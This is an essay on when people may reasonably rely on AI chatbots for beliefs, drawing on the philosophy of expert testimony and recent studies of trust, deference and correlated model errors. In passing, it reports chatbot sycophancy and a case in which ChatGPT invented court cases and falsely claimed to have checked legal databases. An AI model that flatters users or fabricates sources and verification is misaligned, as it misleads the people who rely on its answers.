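# Epistemic dependence on AI systems and its effect on users' openness to counterargument

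## What does it mean to depend on an AI system for one's beliefs?

Epistemic dependence means believing something because a source says so, without having the evidence oneself. Almost everyone depends in this way on doctors, teachers and reference books, and philosophers have long argued over when it is reasonable. Chatbots, programs that use large language models to answer questions in conversation, are now another such source. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found in a poll published in June that 29% of US adults turn to AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from roughly 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but this does not show that they could tell whether it was correct.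 Philosophers ask when a person who cannot check a system's answers may still reasonably believe them. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on how far people do believe them, and on whether a conversation with a chatbot leaves people more or less willing to hear arguments from anyone else.

Suppose a doctor offers a 55-year-old man a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. He is inclined to refuse because an uncle had muscle pain on the same drug. He asks a chatbot and reads several paragraphs on risks and side effects, ending with the conclusion that the drug is probably worth taking for someone like him. He has no way to check the trials behind the answer, but he accepts it. The next evening, a friend tells him he is making a mistake.

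The man has relied on the chatbot. *Reliance* means using a source's answer as a basis for belief or action, whatever one feels about the source. If he also used the answer in place of his own judgement on the question, he showed *deference*. How much the uncle's muscle pain should then count is disputed. On the *preemption* view, an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, while on the *total evidence view* it is one strong reason to weigh together with them. He may have grounds for his deference, for example if he has read a test of the chatbot's accuracy on medical questions. If he has no grounds for thinking the chatbot reliable, and would not notice if it stopped being reliable, he shows *deference without reasons*, even if the answer is right.

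The friend could offer *rebutting evidence*, which is evidence that the claim is false, such as "A big trial found almost no benefit for men like you." The friend could also offer *undermining evidence*, which suggests that the source is unreliable, such as "That chatbot invented a study when I asked about my knee." This leaves open whether the man should take the statin. His *trust calibration* is the match, over many such questions, between how far he trusts the chatbot's answers and how often they are right. Accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*.

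The chatbot's behavior also matters. Language models are prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. If the man had begun by saying that he hated the idea of taking pills for life, the chatbot might have sided with him. He was using a *default chatbot*, a model as its maker ships it, with no instruction to persuade, agree or disagree. Many experiments give their models such instructions, so their results may not hold for default chatbots.

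### Hardwig's case for depending on others

The man believes something for which he has no evidence of his own. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), which concerns reliance on human experts, argues that such belief is not in itself a failing, and that a responsible person need not have read the trials.

John Hardwig starts with a list of his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of the carburettor, and that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular type. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these, but not for all of them, since "intellect is too small and life too short". So either most of his beliefs are irrational, or a person can have good reasons for a belief without having the evidence for it.

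Hardwig argues that a belief can be rational even if the person who holds it lacks the evidence for it. Suppose that A, an expert, has good reasons to believe some claim, and that B, a layman, does not. B may still have good reasons to believe *that A has good reasons*, for instance because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that this is enough to make B's belief in the claim rational, even if B has not done the inquiry, could never become competent to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and might not understand it. He finds the alternative absurd because more is known in any complex culture than one person could know. If rational belief required personal evidence, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

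Hardwig says that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim gets no stronger when B finds out about A. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that B's good reason to think that A has good reasons is evidence, for B, that the claim is true. Almassi's wording is more natural and removes an air of paradox. The disagreement makes little difference here, though. Hardwig himself says in a footnote that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's, and on either account B must have *some* grounds concerning A, which deference without reasons lacks.

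Hardwig then considers the ideal of thinking for oneself, which he traces to Kant. He grants that a talented person could avoid depending on any given expert, but argues that someone who tried to avoid depending on experts in every area would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Vetting experts by asking other experts only lengthens the chain of dependence, because if B asks expert C about expert A, B now relies on C's opinion of A. Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to make up one's own mind.

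Hardwig says that a layman can raise an objection but must let the expert judge it, because only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is any good. The layman may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to him. The one large exception is that he may refuse to defer if he has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying, or covering for colleagues. In the terms of the statin case, a layman should pass rebutting evidence to the expert but may act on undermining evidence himself. A perfectly rational patient could therefore look stubborn to his friend, because he hears about the trial, admits that he cannot answer it, and still believes what the cardiologist told him until the cardiologist has looked at it.

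Hardwig ends by asking whether B *knows* the claim or merely believes it rationally. His example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Some 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind it wanted. No single author could have done the work, and many could not have said how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that if anybody knows the result, either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual member does. He thinks the communal answer may be easier to accept but leaves the choice to the reader.

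A chatbot doesn't fit this scheme well. Hardwig insists that a sound chain of appeals must end with someone who has the evidence, but a chatbot that answers a question about statins has not run the trials, so it seems closer to the go-between C than to the expert A. It also complicates his way of handling objections. The man with the statin will probably take his friend's point back to the same chatbot, and if the chatbot is sycophantic, its answer may depend on how he words the question.

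### Trust, reliance and deference

Discussions of chatbots often use "trust" for all three of these, and the experiments are hard to interpret unless one distinguishes them. Automation researchers mostly follow Lee and See, who define trust as a person's *attitude* that an agent will help them achieve their goals. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) repeats this definition. Reliance is *behaviour*, which an observer can see when a user accepts or rejects advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, points out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

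Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who used AI constantly despite thinking poorly of its accuracy. The students thought highly of their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them anything, for fear of looking incompetent. One called AI terrible at maths and added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but a questionnaire about trust might have wrongly suggested that these students relied more on their teaching assistants than on AI.

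Philosophers use "trust" to mean more than reliance. *An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications* (Dormandy, 2020) retells the story of Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him but did not trust him to be punctual, since they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had overslept. Trust in this sense includes expecting something of a person, as well as expecting that it will happen. The chatbot experiments mostly record just the expectation that the system will perform, which many philosophers would call mere reliance.

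Deference is a way of forming a belief, and it is the hardest of the three to observe. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference on difficult problems as relying on another because one perceives it as more capable than oneself. The man might rely on the chatbot without deferring to it, filling his prescription despite private doubts because his next appointment is a month away. He might also weigh the answer against everything else he knows and reach the same conclusion. An experimenter who records only whether people followed the advice cannot distinguish either case from deference. Trust scores do not resolve this either. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on AI use, notes that neither a high score nor a low one can establish good judgement.

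### How researchers measure openness

*Openness to counterargument* is readiness to consider an opposing argument and to change one's view in proportion to its strength. Because the change must be proportionate, someone who drops a belief at the first weak objection is pliable rather than open. A person can still be fully open if they hear out a weak objection and keep their view. Researchers have four main ways of measuring this openness, and none captures it fully.

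The most common measure is a belief rating taken before and after a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain why. A language model condensed each reply into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then had a conversation with a chatbot that produced counterarguments, and rated the same statement again.

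Costello and colleagues list ways in which a fall from 80 to 60 in a participant's rating could mislead. Spelling out one's evidence just before the first rating may already shift that rating. The statement being rated often includes the evidence the participant cited, so a participant who lowers the rating may be conceding only that this evidence was bad. And because the analysis kept only people who started at 50 or above, some of them might have drifted downwards anyway. The effect persisted when the team took the first rating earlier and when they left the cited evidence out of the statement. To account for the drift, they added a control group who chatted about unrelated subjects, such as cats versus dogs. These checks are careful, but the ratings don't show how good an argument was needed to change someone's mind, or how that person would treat the next argument from somebody else.

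Measuring people's stated certainty adds a little information. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of sycophantic AI, participants answered separate questions after a conversation about how much they now agreed with a statement and how confident they were in their opinion. Asking both is useful because a person may become much more confident without agreeing any more than before. But certainty is a poor proxy for a closed mind. People can be very sure and still listen, and becoming surer is the right response to good evidence. Measured by certainty alone, a person with no firm view and no wish to discuss the matter will score as open.

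Psychologists also have questionnaires on *actively open-minded thinking*, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise the view when one finds it. *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload* (2025) quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron's explanation that "active" means seeking out such evidence rather than waiting for it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reproduces some typical items, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). One is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Another, which is easy to agree with, says that people should always take account of evidence against their opinions. The scales measure people's general views about good thinking, so someone may sincerely endorse every item and still refuse to reconsider a particular belief, such as one about statins.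 The timing of a questionnaire can also distort the scores. For one set of scores, Costello and colleagues use a questionnaire that people filled in about twelve days after the chatbot had argued with them. By then, those who had changed their minds may have come to see themselves as more open-minded.

Researchers can also study openness to counterargument by observing what people do when they meet a real opponent. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants discuss a social issue with a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or stayed balanced, and then discuss the same issue with another person. Those who had talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more, while those who had talked to the supportive one used more agreeable language with their human partner. Which group seems more open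 therefore depends on whether openness is measured by opinion change or agreeable language. Song and colleagues interpret the larger opinion changes as openness, which is plausible, but people might also change their opinions because a chatbot has worn them down. Because every group talked to a chatbot, the study cannot show whether any of them was more likely to change their opinions than people who had not.

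### Being moved and being movable

We cannot tell how open someone will be to counterargument from how much a chatbot has changed their mind. The man with the statin went from refusing the drug to accepting it, but he could still respond to his friend's objections in different ways. He may meet each one with a paragraph he remembers from the chatbot's answer, or he may be readier to think again because he discovered he had been wrong once. If the chatbot had merely confirmed his first inclination, it would not have changed his mind, but it could still have made him harder for his friend to persuade.

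The two came apart in an experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy with their group, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot whose instructions were to stay neutral and help them examine their own views, which makes it quite unlike a default chatbot. Others watched an irrelevant video. On a seven-point scale the chatbot users shifted by 0.42 points on average before the discussion, against 0.24 for the video watchers. During the discussion the order reversed, with 0.55 points for the chatbot users and 0.70 for the others. Over the whole session the totals were nearly equal, at 0.73 and 0.79. (They are smaller than the sum of the stages because some people moved and then moved back.)

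Judging by the discussion stage alone, the chatbot seems to have made people more resistant to one another. Yet their discussions scored higher on a quality index that includes respect for counterarguments, although the gain on that component was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues suspect that the chatbot users had done some of their reconsidering before the discussion, and they decline to treat a change of belief as good or bad in itself. An experiment that stopped when the chatbot conversation ended would have measured only the 0.42. To find out whether people have become easier or harder to persuade, researchers need a second persuader who argues with them afterward, and a comparison group who meet that persuader without talking to a chatbot first.

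## How much weight should a reliable AI's answer get against one's own reasons?

Suppose the chatbot in the statin case is reliable on such questions and the man has good grounds for thinking so. (How he could get those grounds is a separate problem.) On the preemption view, he should stop counting his uncle's muscle pain against the drug, while on the total evidence view, he should weigh it along with the chatbot's answer. Philosophers first had this argument about human experts, and most of their examples are still about people.

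### Replacing one's reasons

The idea of preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it to explain political authority. Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she argues that people should let a source preempt their own reasons if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the source than by working the matter out alone. They still have their own reasons, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is late but does not weigh her lateness against the law.

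The main support for preemption is Raz's *track-record argument*, which Lackey quotes and then attacks in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does. He makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's verdict some extra weight whenever it differs from his. In the cases where this brings him over to the authority's side, his error rate falls to the authority's. In the cases where it doesn't, he keeps making mistakes at his own higher rate. He can bring his whole record up to the authority's level only by siding with it every time. Zagzebski adds experiments in which one of two lights flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always pick green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by picking green on about three quarters of the trials, and are right only about 62.5% of the time.

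Lackey replies that this argument doesn't require anyone to *replace* their reasons. A person could consider all of them, give the authority's verdict enough weight that it always outweighs them, and be right just as often. She also thinks some policies are better than always complying, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong.

Arnon Keren accepts preemption but doubts the track-record argument, because someone who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement and so avoid a false belief. Zagzebski answers that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that one still does best by copying the authority. Keren bases his own case for preemption on trust. He argues that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, which a listener who keeps his own reasons in play has not done. In *Epistemic Authority* (2022), a survey of the debate, Jäger objects that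 this leaves open whether it is rational to trust anyone in that way, and that people can lower their guard only partly.

### Ninety against seventy

A numerical example makes the disagreement between the two sides clearer. Suppose an AI and a user answer a set of yes/no questions, where either answer is equally likely beforehand. The AI gets 90% right and the user gets 70%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is as likely to be wrong on questions the user gets right as on those the user gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, on average, both will be right on 63, only the AI on 27, only the user on 7, and neither on 3.

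If the AI and the user disagree about a question, it is one of the 34 that only one of them gets right. The AI is right on 27 of those, or about 79%. Odds give the same result. The AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the user's are 2.33 to 1, which makes the odds 9 to 2.33 in the AI's favour. If they agree, multiplying their odds gives 21 to 1 that they are right, or about 95%.

Someone who preempts will be 90% confident whether or not he agrees with the AI. Under both views, then, the user accepts the AI's answer on every question and is right on 90 out of 100. As Lackey says, the track-record argument therefore gives no reason to prefer either view. It counts only against a user who sometimes sides with himself for no special reason. If he did so in half of the disagreements, picked at random, he would get 80 right. The two views differ on how confident the user should be, and on these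 assumptions the total evidence view is more accurate, since 90% is too high after a disagreement and too low after an agreement. The difference can affect what people do. A patient who wants to be at least 85% sure before starting a treatment would start it if he preempted, but would hold off if he weighed his own contrary opinion.

An unusually strong private reason can make it better for the user to follow his own opinion than the AI's. His 70% is an average, and he will have much better evidence on some questions than on others. Suppose the hundred questions include ten on which he is 95% likely to be right. If he disagrees with the AI on one of these, the odds are 19 to 9 in his favour, or about 68%. He would do better by following his own opinion on these ten and the AI's on the rest than by always following the AI.

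But the gain is only half a correct answer per hundred questions. If he overrides the AI in just one ordinary disagreement because he wrongly thinks he has a strong reason, he loses about 0.6 of a correct answer on average, which more than cancels the gain. So whether making exceptions helps depends on how well he can tell a strong reason from a strong feeling. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* makes a similar case for full deference. A perfect reasoner might give their own assessment a little weight beside the expert's, but real people overrate their own judgement, so they may do better not to weigh the two at all. This is a good practical argument, although on this view weighing would still be right for anyone who could do it properly.

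### Evidence the AI has already used

The best argument for preemption is also an argument against the example's assumption that errors are independent. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea of simultaneity. Sara's lifetime of experience seems to support the idea, but Einstein had such experience too and took it into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice, and any shift away from his view is probably a mistake. Grundmann concludes that an expert's judgement makes the layperson's own reasons unusable, just as learning that objects are under a red lamp makes it pointless to keep checking whether they look red.

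Suppose that, in the 90/70 example, the user is still right on 70% of the questions, but the AI's answer already takes into account everything in his opinion. He then agrees with the AI 75% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

| Average over 100 questions | Independent errors | AI has already used the user's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 67.5 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 22.5 |
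| Only the user right | 7 | 2.5 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 7.5 |
| Chance that the AI is right if they disagree | 79% | 90% |
| Chance that the AI is right if they agree | 95% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, the user's reasons add no further weight, so his own opinion should not change his confidence. A person who weighs all the evidence and a person who preempts, letting the AI's answer replace his own reasons, will both be 90% confident.

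Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief together with an independent reason of one's own supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone. This holds in the left-hand column but not in the right-hand one. Jäger doubts that double counting is a problem, because "my reason" and "the expert believes this partly because of my reason" are two different reasons. They are different, but the user's reason adds support only if it still carries information once he knows the expert's verdict.

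Most real cases fall between the two columns. If the man typed in the story about his uncle and the chatbot handled it competently, he is close to the right-hand column. If he kept it to himself, he may be closer to the left. It also matters whether the user and the chatbot reached their answers independently. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when they have not just adopted one another's opinions. By the same reasoning, someone who reads the chatbot's answer before thinking about the question has no independent opinion to add to it. And if the chatbot leaned towards a view the user had already stated, their agreement is worth less than 95%.

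### What preemption may cost

Experts can overlook reasons that a novice has noticed. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Maria Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough, changed the route and took off without explanation. Bocheński followed him. He couldn't know whether the instructor had considered everything in his plan, and preemption would have him set aside his own reasons even if the instructor had missed them.

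Grundmann's version of preemption avoids this result because it has conditions. The expert's verdict replaces a layperson's reason only if the layperson has no cause to think the expert lacks it. Preemption also lapses if there is reason to think that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* similarly defends a narrower thesis that permits disagreement in a limited range of cases. These concessions let people use their own reasons in most of the cases where those reasons could have made a difference.

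An earlier paper by Jan Constantin and Grundmann makes a further exception, which works less well. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say the question is no longer within the astronomer's area of authority, because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's. Jäger points out that, by that reasoning, the astronomer would also lose authority if the layperson looked up and *saw* the comet.

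Lackey is more worried about bad authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachers are more likely to be right than he is, because the group gave him the beliefs he judges with. If he then preempts, no contrary evidence can count against what they teach him. Jäger, himself a critic of preemption, replies that such teachers are not better placed to know anything, so they were never authorities on a definition that requires real superiority. He admits that this does not help people who pick the wrong authorities.

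Grundmann replies that preemption blocks only reasons from the expert's own subject. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient may not appeal to his own ideas about medicine, but he can reflect that he has never heard of such a prescription, which suggests that other doctors would disagree. If his community had no access to other doctors, he would lack that reason too, and Grundmann accepts that it would then be rational to believe the doctor. He also denies that apparent absurdity is a good reason to reject an answer. For example, in the Monty Hall puzzle, a player picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to show that the prize is not there. Switching to the remaining door raises the player's chances from one third to two thirds, yet about 85% of people keep their first choice.

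The belief in the 4,000 pills is hard to accept. But the total evidence view does not help the man raised among white supremacists either, because most of the evidence he would weigh comes from the same people.

Critics also complain that preemption cuts believers off from their own grounds. Jäger and Dormandy object that a person with good reasons of their own has to stop basing the belief on them, which looks like a step backwards. Lackey thinks the damage may show up years later, if the person stops trusting the authority. They will then have little to go on, because they never needed to hear opposing views or work through the evidence. Grundmann answers that a layperson can adopt the expert's view first and then use their own reasons to work out why the expert is right, without resting the belief on those reasons. That would preserve some understanding, but only in people who take the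 second step. Trent Dougherty doubts that anyone can preempt at all, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology deserves a closer look.

### Can an AI system be an authority?

If an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, it is doubtful that any AI system qualifies. Rico Hauswald favours a functional account, on which an authority has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, draws on Hauswald's work to argue that there could be *artificial epistemic authorities*. Some AI systems already give information and advice as human experts do, and in some fields they make fewer errors than those experts. Users often cannot follow how these systems reach an answer, but most patients cannot follow a cardiologist's reasoning either. Zagzebski had already allowed that a GPS can be authoritative for a driver, though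 she thinks authority between people is stronger because it involves trust.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Both objections may be right about the words "authority" and "expert", but if an AI is right 90% of the time, its answer still shifts the odds by 9 to 1, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible.

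Lange defines *AI preemptionism* as the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority, within its domain, should preempt the user's own reasons. He sees the appeal of this view, since a narrow system does not get tired and may have a better record than any human. But he thinks AI strengthens the old objections to preemptionism. Users who know of a system's excellent record may assume that its output already reflects their own reasons when it does not. Algorithms also influence what people see, so users may find it harder to notice that their sources have become unreliable, and the systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. Finally, a doctor who drops her own reading of a scan in favour of an unexplained verdict gives up her reasons without receiving any others.

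The last two points fit an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can express doubt and will give reasons on request, though those reasons may not be what led to the answer. The first point fits chatbots well, since the man with the statin cannot tell from several fluent paragraphs whether his uncle made any difference to the conclusion. But Lange presents this as a risk and does not measure how often users make the mistake.

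### Lange's conditions in practice

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view of AI, which he turns into a rule. The user should defer to an artificial authority unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
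- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's rule involves less weighing than one would expect from a total evidence view, because the user defers whenever none of the conditions holds. In the 90/70 example, weighing the evidence would leave the user 79% confident in the AI's answer after a disagreement, while Lange's rule only requires him to accept it. Grundmann would also let a layperson use unshared evidence and the dissent of other experts. So although Lange and Grundmann are on opposite sides of the debate, they would give a user nearly the same instructions.

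The man with the statin can manage the last condition fairly well, because he knows what he typed. If he forgot to mention that he once had muscle pain on a similar drug, he can add it and ask again, as Lange recommends. But he may be unable to judge whether the revised answer gives the new fact the right weight.

He can also look for an authority that disagrees, such as a pharmacist. (A second chatbot is a weaker check, since systems with similar training may make the same mistakes.) It is less clear what he should do if he finds one. Two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time cancel out when they disagree, and on the total evidence view his own 70% would then decide the matter. Worsnip reports that Michael Huemer warns against this. Huemer argues that a question the experts cannot settle is probably hard, and that a layperson who thinks he can settle it is being arrogant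 and should suspend judgement. The user's 70% is an average over all the questions, and he should not assume that it holds for the ones that divide the experts.

The man mostly can't check the other two conditions himself, so he depends on other people's tests. A tool that reads one kind of scan can have a validated domain, and Lange thinks that some medical imaging systems come close to deserving deference. A general chatbot will answer almost anything, so he would have to know which medical topics anyone had tested it on. To detect recurring errors, he would need many answers that he could check, and his friend's story about the invented knee study is a single case.

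Lange puts part of this burden on developers. He says a system must show sustained accuracy and let users notice when a condition holds, and he concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. But a source that falls short of authority still deserves some weight. If a user is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI will be right in about 63% of their disagreements.

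### Experts as advisers

Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers rather than authorities, and always weigh their testimony with the other evidence. Her model is the expert witness, because jurors hear experts from both sides and have to reach their own verdict. An adviser should therefore be able to explain a judgement and answer challenges to it. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda may know this is true, but she has seen none of the test results and cannot answer his questions, so Lackey thinks she should not simply assert the diagnosis as his expert.

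One difficulty is that a complete novice has nothing to weigh the advice against. Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may have no idea how to assess the reply. Lackey says the novice can still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, and may give her testimony so much weight that he is almost certain to accept it. Worsnip is more sympathetic to full deference in such cases. He thinks people without the training to read climate data make a mistake if they try to judge it for themselves, even if they happen to reach the right answer.

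A chatbot looks like a natural adviser because, unlike Matilda, it can answer questions for as long as the patient likes. This is useful when its explanation reminds him of something relevant he had left out. It is riskier when he is deciding which source to believe. Lackey suggests that people who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains things clearly and listens well. Among human experts, those qualities may sometimes go with knowledge. But a chatbot can be just as clear and attentive when its answer is wrong, so the man should not let its manner raise his estimate of how often it is right.

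## How can someone who cannot check a chatbot's answers know that it is reliable?

All of this assumes that the man with the statin has some idea how often his chatbot is right. He cannot find out by checking its answers, because he would need the knowledge he is asking for. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses the same difficulty with human sources. Goldman's *novice* has to choose between two experts who contradict each other, and has no opinions in their field that he trusts enough to test them with. Most of what they say is *esoteric*, meaning that he cannot tell whether it is true, but some of it is *exoteric*, meaning that he can.

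Hardwig described a layman's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replies that a novice can have reasons to think one expert better informed than another, and he lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, credentials and other ratings, interests and biases, and track records. The man could use the same evidence to choose between the chatbot and a pharmacist who disagrees with it, or to decide whether to believe the chatbot at all.

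### Arguments and agreement

A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because only experts can check most of its premises. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and her rival never replies, she probably knows more. Goldman is warier of relying on quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

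A chatbot weakens both signs, since it is just as smooth when it is wrong and can reply to almost any objection within seconds. If the man passes on the pharmacist's objection, the chatbot will produce three paragraphs in reply, and the pharmacist, who has other customers waiting, may never respond to them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 questions. The models whose written answers kept most closely to the question tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46). Fifteen models are too few to establish that more responsive models are less accurate, but the result gives no sign that a responsive answer is more likely to be correct.

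Agreement between sources seems more promising, and Goldman shows when it helps. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right, however many of them there are. In general, a second source's agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by the chance that the second agrees when the first is right, divided by the chance that it agrees when the first is wrong.

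Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of yes/no questions, so the odds that a given answer is right are 9 to 1. If a second chatbot is equally accurate and errs independently, it is 9 times as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one. Its agreement then raises the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if the second chatbot repeats 95% of the first one's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, it is only about 1.19 times as likely to agree with a right answer, and its agreement raises a user's confidence only from 90% to 91%.

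Real models look more like the second case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three models from different companies and found an average correlation of 0.77, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In the Colombian study, models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same one of the three wrong options 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, though the weakest models, which scored under 60%, must have lowered the result. Better models don't solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Shared training data is a likely cause, but some of the overlap may come from faulty questions, because a few of the hardest Colombian ones asked about a document that nobody had shown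 the models.

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly does not show whether its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each of a set of hard science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so that error rate is out of date, but a newer model could also repeat a mistake. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than a smaller model in the same family without being any more accurate.

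So agreement is much stronger evidence when the man gets it from a pharmacist who reached her view without a chatbot. Disagreement between two chatbots is also useful, because it shows him that at least one of them is wrong.

### Credentials, interests and track record

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners themselves accept. A chatbot's nearest equivalent is a benchmark score. When a human candidate passes a law exam, we assume that she can also advise a client on a point the exam left out. Manrique and colleagues give reason to doubt that inference for models. The best model they tested got 90.5% on multiple-choice questions, but when the models had to write out answers, as they usually must when people ask for legal advice, none scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. That score measures how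 closely an answer matches an expert's, not the share of answers that were right. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist.

It also matters who awards the credential. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies cannot credibly grade their own products and that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the tests. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), calls for new credentialing systems and for agreed thresholds of competence in each domain before AI systems are widely used. If such systems existed, the man could rely on a chatbot's certificate much as he relies on the pharmacist's licence.

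Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The man can work out that the chatbot's maker wants him to come back, and that a sycophantic answer might encourage him to. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't help him choose between chatbots whose makers all want the same thing. He can at least ask again in a new conversation without revealing which answer he hopes for.

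Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess now may later become easy for anyone to check. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about eclipses. Track records are easier to establish for chatbots than for human experts, because researchers can put thousands of questions to the same system.

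The man's own record of the chatbot is less useful. He can see that its advice fixed his boiler, but he can't tell whether a statin prevented a heart attack. Good advice about boilers is also little evidence that its advice about statins is good. And companies keep changing their models, so a record from the spring may not apply to the system he is using by the autumn.

### Magnus's objection, and chatbots that cite sources

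Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots undermine most of the methods people use to judge claims they find online. People ask whether the source is an authority, whether it writes as an expert would, and whether the claim is plausible. They also test the source on things they already know (*calibration*) and believe only what several sources say (*sampling*).

Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models how people talk and has no separate access to what they are talking about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. The style of an answer doesn't show whether it is reliable, because a chatbot can imitate any expert's style. Checking whether a claim is plausible can only rule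 it out. For example, ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after James, Popper and C. I. Lewis, which a reader who knows no philosophy can reject because two of the names don't match.

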